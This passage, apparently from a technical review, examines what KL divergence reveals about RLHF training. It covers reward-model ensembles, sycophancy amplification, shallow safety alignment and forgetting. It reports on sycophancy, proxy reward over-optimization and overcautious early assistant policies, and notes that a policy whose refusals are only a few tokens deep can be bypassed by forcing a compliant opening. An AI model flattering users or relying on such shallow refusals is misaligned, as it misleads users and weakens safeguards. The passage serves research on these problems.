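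Averaging the scores of several reward models can reduce errors that differ between them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the gold reward of the optimal policy then approaches the best achievable value at the same λ, and the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√m for m models. They assume that the models are right on average, so the result doesn't cover shared errors, such as those caused by a bias in the comparisons used to train all the models.

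The covariance formula can also predict the gold frontier. If the sampled responses also have gold scores, the covariance of those scores with the weights w gives the gold reward of the policy that is optimal for the proxy. In the earlier example from Dandapanthula and colleagues, a sample of 10,000 would contain about ten of the rare bad responses that the proxy overrates, and the formula would predict that gold reward falls by about 0.96 at λ = 0.1. Every sample needs a gold score, which is expensive to get from people but practical to get from a larger reward model.

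### Checking a frontier plot

Before accepting that one method has a better frontier than another, a reader should check:

- whether every curve uses KL(π‖π0), with the same initial policy, prompts and sampling temperature.
- whether the researchers tuned each method equally well. On the safety task above, the settings changed PPO's gain by more than the gap between its best run and the limit.
- whether the gap is larger than the variation between seeds. Five of the GRPO summarization runs had the same listed settings, and their gains ranged from 0.249 to 0.277. With only one run per method, a gap of that size would mean little.
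- whether the measured points support the curve. Brown and colleagues smoothed their frontiers, and He and colleagues fitted a quadratic to each method's points. Such curves can show a lead at values of KL where a method has no measured policy.
- whether the lead holds for a reward that wasn't used in training, or for human judgements. The frontiers for DAR use scores from the same model that supplied its training reward.
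- whether response length explains the gain. When He and colleagues removed the penalty toward π0 altogether, DAR wrote needlessly long responses, and 8% of them never reached an end marker. In a separate test with the penalty in place, DAR scored higher than GRPO and RLOO on a conversation benchmark while its responses stayed about as long as the initial model's. Those of GRPO and RLOO grew by 16% to 18%, so length is an unlikely explanation for DAR's lead there.
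- whether the estimates of KL and reward are precise enough. At the end of run B in the example above, underestimating KL by 0.4 nats would look the same as about 0.09 points of extra reward. A frontier keeps the best points, so it favours policies whose measured KL was too low or whose measured reward was too high by chance. Researchers can correct for this by measuring the selected policies again on fresh responses.

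## What KL says about changes in a particular behaviour

KL reflects every difference between two policies' responses, but people who train or audit a model usually care about specific behaviours, such as how often it refuses a request or agrees with a false claim. A policy's KL from π0 limits how much the rate of such a behaviour can have changed. Even when the KL is large, though, the rate may not have changed at all, and the KL doesn't show which behaviours changed or in which direction.

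### The largest change that KL allows

Take one prompt and sort the possible responses into those that show the behaviour and those that don't. Let p0 be the probability of the behaviour under π0 and p its probability after training. Sorting responses into groups can't increase KL, by the data processing inequality, so

KL(π‖π0) ≥ p · log(p/p0) + (1 − p) · log[(1 − p)/(1 − p0)].

The right-hand side is the KL between two policies with only two possible responses, as in the earlier example with A and B. The two sides are equal when training changes only how often the behaviour occurs.

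*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026), a study of how far companies can shift the recommendations of the AI models they buy, uses this formula to calculate the minimum KL needed to reverse a recommendation. If a model recommends one of two options 90% of the time, bringing that down to 50% takes at least 0.51 nats. From 99% it takes at least 1.61 nats, and from 99.9% at least 2.76. The table gives the same calculation for the rarer option, along with the highest rate that option can reach with a small KL.

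| Initial rate | Highest rate at 0.1 nats | Highest rate at 1 nat | KL needed for 50% | KL needed for 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 22% | 2.76 | 6.91 |
| 1% | 8% | 36% | 1.61 | 4.61 |
| 10% | 26% | 69% | 0.51 | 2.30 |

One nat is enough to raise a behaviour from 1% of responses to more than a third, and 4.6 nats are enough to raise it to 100%. Many reinforcement learning runs reach 10 nats. At that distance, the inequality rules out a rise to 100% only for behaviours that appear in fewer than one in 22,000 responses from π0.

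Removing a rare behaviour takes far less KL than creating a common one. Eliminating it entirely requires only −log(1 − p0), where p0 is the behaviour's initial rate, or about 0.01 nats for a rate of 1%. Training could therefore eliminate a rare but dangerous type of response while barely increasing the KL from the initial policy.

The inequality applies to each prompt separately, but researchers report KL averaged over prompts. If a behaviour rises from 1% to 100% on one prompt in a hundred and nothing changes elsewhere, the average KL is about 0.046 nats. The measurement could also miss the change, because a random sample of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of including none of the affected ones. A low average KL is thus weak evidence that a model still behaves as before on a narrow topic, such as questions about one medicine.

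*TMS* (2026), a paper on a method of supervised fine-tuning, proves a similar limit for any score between 0 and 1, such as accuracy. The average score can change by at most the average of √(2 · KL) over the prompts. Pinsker's inequality gives a limit half as large, √(KL/2), so a KL of 0.02 nats on every prompt limits the change in accuracy to 10 percentage points. The limit holds only if researchers measure KL and accuracy on the same prompts.

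KL can also be large when nothing of interest has changed. If a long response has twenty places where π0 is equally likely to use either of two synonyms, such as "begin" and "start", a policy that always uses the same one has a KL of 20 · log 2, or about 14 nats. That is about three times the KL needed to raise a behaviour from 1% of responses to all of them.

### Predicting the direction and size of a change

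To predict how a behaviour will change, a researcher needs to know how it relates to the reward. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive this relation for any behaviour and apply it to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong.

Let g(y) be 1 if a response shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The optimal policy's gain in reward is the covariance of the reward with the weights exp(r/λ)/Z, and the change in the behaviour's rate has the same form, with g in place of the reward:

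change in rate = Cov(g, exp(r/λ)) / Z,

where the covariance is over π0's responses to the prompt. The behaviour becomes more common if the responses that show it have larger weights, on average, than the responses that don't.

For small changes, the covariance leads to a simple formula in KL. When λ is large, exp(r/λ) is close to 1 + r/λ and Z is close to a constant, which gives

change in rate ≈ Cov(g, r)/λ = ρ · σg · σ/λ.

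Here ρ is the correlation between the behaviour and the reward, σg is the standard deviation of the behaviour, and σ is that of the reward. In the same range, KL is about σ²/(2λ²), as in the square-root argument for reward, so σ/λ is about √(2 · KL). Therefore

change in rate ≈ ρ · σg · √(2 · KL), with σg = √(p0 · (1 − p0)).

Suppose 20% of π0's responses flatter the user, and flattery has a correlation of 0.1 with the reward. Then σg is 0.4, and at 0.5 nats the rate of flattery should rise by 0.1 · 0.4 · 1, or 4 percentage points. The next table compares this approximation with the exact result when the rewards of flattering and other responses follow normal distributions with the same spread. The last column gives the highest rate that the two-outcome inequality allows.

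| KL in nats | Approximate rate | Exact rate | Highest rate allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 24% | 66% |
| 2 | 28% | 29% | 100% |
| 8 | 36% | 40% | 100% |

The approximation is still useful at 8 nats, and the actual change is far below the limit. Doubling the rate of flattery accounts for about 0.11 of the 8 nats, and the rest comes from favouring high-reward responses within each group.

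A behaviour that is uncorrelated with the reward shouldn't change at first, however common it is. The change is also small when p0 is close to 0 or 1. Shapira and colleagues point out that if a model is confident of its answer whatever the user believes, there is little sycophancy for training to amplify. But a rare behaviour can still become common if the reward strongly favours it. In the earlier example of a proxy that overrated bad responses, optimization raised their share from 0.1% to 96%.

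Best-of-n follows a similar rule, with a power of the reward quantile u in place of exp(r/λ):

change in rate = n · Cov(g, uⁿ⁻¹).

Best-of-16 has a KL of 1.84 nats from the initial policy. It returns a behaviour 81% of the time if that behaviour appears in exactly the top 10% of responses by reward, and almost never if it appears in exactly the bottom 10%.

A researcher can estimate these covariances, like the best possible frontier, from π0's responses before any training, but must also label the behaviour in those responses. A rare behaviour requires a large sample. The formula with exp(r/λ) describes only the exact optimum and does not cover changes unrelated to the reward.

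### How labelers' preferences become a reward gap

When training changes the policy only slightly, sycophancy rises on a prompt if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues trace this difference in reward to the comparisons used to train the reward model. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the reward model fits them perfectly, the difference equals the average log-odds that a person prefers an agreeing response to a correcting one.

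People can prefer agreement in most comparisons without producing such a gap, because a few responses that almost always lose can sharply lower the average log-odds. For example, 95% of agreeing responses might beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 5% win only once in 10,000 comparisons. People then prefer the agreeing response in 57% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are 0.95 · 0.41 − 0.05 · 9.21, or about −0.08, so the reward model gives agreement a slightly lower average score.

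Shapira and colleagues suggest that labelers might favour agreement because an agreeing response can seem more supportive and because a labeler may share the user's mistake. They conjecture that the second effect is stronger when the labeler also wrote the prompt, but they didn't test this.

### Experiments on sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding pressure from the user to factual questions from an existing sycophancy test. In some prompts, the user admitted to being unsure but suggested a wrong answer, such as that muscle turns into fat without exercise. In others, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure.

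For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 responses under an instruction to support the user's view and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. They scored all 128 with three open reward models, ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the responses written to support the user's view had the higher average reward. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

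The researchers then tested whether this gap predicts how optimization changes sycophancy. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-n to a separate 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning only. As n grew, the model became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. The best-of-n formula gives the same KL for both groups at any n, so the same increase in KL accompanied opposite changes in behaviour.

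They also compared the supervised model with a version trained further with PPO, and the PPO version was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts. This comparison covers only one pair of models and didn't measure KL, so it can't test the formula for the size of the change. The two instructions may also have produced different styles as well as different answers. If the reward models scored an encouraging tone higher, some of the measured gap would come from tone rather than agreement. This is less of a concern for the best-of-n result, because the model that produced those responses was given neither instruction.

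### Why the direction can reverse

As λ falls, exp(r/λ) gives more weight to the highest rewards. The average reward of each group then matters less than its best responses, and the direction of the change can reverse. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a simple family of cases. In one, half of π0's responses agree with the user, and all of these have a reward of 1. Of the responses that correct the user, 99% have a reward of 0 and 1% have a reward of 3.

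| λ | KL in nats | Rate of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| no training | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.18 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 5.0 | 3% |

Agreement has a higher average reward than correction (1 against 0.03), so light training makes the policy more sycophantic. Stronger training shifts the policy toward the rare excellent corrections and nearly eliminates agreement. If the two groups' reward distributions were swapped, light training would reduce sycophancy and stronger training would bring it back.

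At every point on this path, the sign of the covariance between the behaviour and the reward under the current policy, not under π0, determines whether the rate rises or falls. That covariance is positive at the start and turns negative once the excellent corrections become common. Stopping an experiment at 0.2 nats could therefore lead to the opposite conclusion about the same reward model from continuing to 5 nats. To extrapolate a behaviour's trend to higher KL, researchers need measurements at several points and, ideally, the spread of rewards within each group.

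### Different changes behind one KL value

Anthropic's researchers encountered a version of this problem with early policies for their 2022 assistant, which they trained to be helpful and harmless. The policies often gave the same exaggerated answer to any remotely sensitive question. For example, they might recommend therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Their harmlessness scores had reached the upper end of the range in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores were still well within the usual range. The researchers concluded that they had trained the policies too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

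The researchers thought harmlessness was easier to learn because a policy only has to recognize a harmful request and decline it. The data also contributed, because crowdworkers had chosen the worse of two responses in harmful conversations, so the comparisons contained little information about what an excellent response would be. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. The average KL of such a policy doesn't reveal the imbalance between harmlessness and helpfulness. Measuring KL separately on the two kinds of prompt would show where the policy had moved more, but the researchers would still need the scores or the responses to know whether it had moved too far.

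The finished models changed by very different amounts on other measures. Training made their sentiment more positive toward every racial and religious group the researchers tested, but had very little effect on a benchmark of social bias. It also made the models less than a tenth as likely to complete the phrase "The CEO was a" with a gendered word.

The change can also be concentrated in a small part of each response. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens. For example, if training raises the probability that a response opens with a refusal from 1% to 99%, but doesn't change how the policy continues after each kind of opening, the KL is 4.5 nats. All of it comes from the opening words, and it averages only 0.015 nats per token over 300 tokens. Anyone who could make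 this policy begin with a few compliant words would then get the same continuation as from π0, even though the policy refuses 99% of the time. Another policy could have the same KL and refuse just as often, but also return to refusing after a compliant opening.

*Sparse but Critical* reports a similar concentration for reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where a program checks the answers. The study compared Qwen2.5-32B with two trained versions, one using DAPO and the other using SimpleRL, a more tightly constrained method based on GRPO. At each position, it measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the trained and original models' next-token probabilities. This divergence is a symmetric relative of KL that can't exceed 0.69 nats. It was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. On average, it was highest at the start of a response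 and rose again slightly at the end.

To test whether the remaining positions mattered, the Qwen team let one model write the response but had the other choose the token wherever the two differed strongly. They scored the results on problems from the AIME mathematics competition and counted a choice only if it changed the token.

| Test and method | Model that writes most of the response | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
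|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | original | 38 | 8% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | trained | 29 | 26% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | original | 280 | 8% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | trained | 173 | 45% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | original | 13 | 5% | over 14% |

The changed tokens made up about 1.5% to 10% of each response. They were enough to give the original model the trained model's accuracy, or to take that accuracy away. In the last row, the mixture scored slightly above the trained model's 12.7%.

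These results also complicate the synonym example, because many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader but led the model into different lines of reasoning. A choice between "begin" and "start" is harmless only if the rest of the response doesn't depend on it. A researcher can't tell from the size of the divergence, or from reading the tokens, whether twenty changed words affect only style or are the reason a model solves a problem.

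The study examined reasoning training, and preference training may spread its changes differently. Supervised fine-tuning of the same model changed far more positions than reasoning training did, and it raised divergence throughout the response.

### KL as a predictor of forgetting

The best case for using KL to predict a specific outcome comes from research on forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL(π0‖π) accounted for most of the variation in forgetting. For their language model result, they trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. They trained dozens of models with different settings, some with supervised fine-tuning and some with GRPO, and measured KL on the new task. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on six unrelated benchmarks in areas such as general knowledge, common sense and programming.

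Reinforcement learning improved the new skill while leaving the old ones almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task but lost old skills, most sharply when the new task was mathematics. Larger Qwen models, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, still showed this trade-off when trained on the chemistry questions.

Shenfeld and colleagues went beyond correlation by changing how far a model had to move from π0. In their image task with odd and even digits, any even label was correct for an even digit, so many policies could be perfectly accurate. They worked out which correct labels would keep the network closest to π0 and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting network forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning also matched that network's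 trade-off between learning and forgetting. Both results suggest that forgetting depends more on the policy a model ends up with than on the algorithm that produced it.

They attribute the small KL of reinforcement learning to its on-policy data, meaning responses that the current model has just written. The model can only reinforce responses that it already produces, whereas supervised data may pull it toward a distant policy. On the chemistry task, two methods that used on-policy data reached the same accuracy as two that used fixed data, with much less KL. Also training on wrong answers made little difference.

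None of this guarantees a link between KL on the new task and old skills. The limit in *TMS* applies only when the KL is measured on the prompts that test those skills. Training could in principle change a network's answers about clothing without changing its answers about digits. The link is an empirical regularity, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know the mechanism behind it.

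### Replications and conflicting results

*Retaining by Doing* confirmed part of the pattern with small Llama and Qwen models. It compared GRPO with supervised training on correct responses from either the initial model itself or a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In all six combinations of model and task for which it reports KL, GRPO had the smallest KL(π0‖π) and the smallest loss of other abilities. Outside that comparison, KL was a poor guide, as the following five results show.

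| Model and training task | Training method | KL(π0‖π) | Loss on other tasks, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | supervised, own responses | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, following instructions | supervised, larger model's responses | 47.8 | 6.2 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | supervised, own responses | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | supervised, larger model's responses | 48.4 | 28.9 |
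| Llama 1B, arithmetic puzzles | GRPO | 70.6 | −0.6 |

The Llama model trained on arithmetic puzzles with GRPO had the largest KL of the five and forgot nothing. The Qwen model with a KL of 3.0 forgot more than twice as much as the one with a KL of 47.8. Each KL estimate used only 100 examples, but sampling error is unlikely to explain differences this large between tasks. A forgetting curve fitted on one task may therefore not apply to another.

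The same study found that adding a KL penalty to GRPO made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. This is consistent with Shenfeld and colleagues, whose reinforcement learning runs stayed close to π0 without a penalty. The finding suggests that on-policy data is the main reason reinforcement learning causes little forgetting. Supervised training on responses the model generated afresh at the start of each epoch also caused little or no forgetting. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) treats the KL and on-policy explanations as complementary, and proposes a form of supervised training that limits the KL of each round of updates.

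*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a less favourable result. It trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on new information, and measured KL per token on the training data and forgetting on tests of mathematics and instruction following. With one dataset, a larger KL went with more forgetting, but with BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the correlation was often negative. Each correlation rests on only six trained models, so the signs could easily be due to chance, and the result is more a failure to replicate than evidence that a larger KL goes with less forgetting.

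*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) starts from the view that KL doesn't fully predict forgetting and looks for an explanation inside the network. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions, supervised fine-tuning learned faster than reinforcement learning but preserved fewer of the original circuits, the groups of components that work together on a task. The comparison covers one model and one kind of task.

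An intervention on language models gives stronger evidence that KL is related to forgetting. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) added a penalty on KL from the initial model to supervised fine-tuning. With λ = 0.001, the models forgot substantially less and learned the new task slightly better than without the penalty. Combining the penalty with replay, which mixes in data resembling what the model saw in earlier training, cut forgetting by more than a factor of seven without hurting performance on the new task. With λ = 0.01 and replay, forgetting almost disappeared, but the models learned the new task slightly less well. The penalty clearly reduces forgetting, but this doesn't establish that two models with the same KL would forget equally.

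Some of the gap between supervised and reinforcement learning may also come from how researchers tune the supervised runs. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that higher learning rates in supervised fine-tuning can improve the new skill but cause large losses elsewhere. *Retaining by Doing* reduced forgetting by lowering the learning rate, but the model then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even after more training. Since the learning rate strongly affected forgetting in both studies, a comparison of methods needs to test a broad range of learning rates.

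*Tune for Retention* also found that losses in different old abilities were highly correlated across training settings, so a single number might predict the average loss. Preference training doesn't change a particular behaviour as consistently. In the sycophancy experiment, the same best-of-n procedure made a model agree more on some prompts and less on others.
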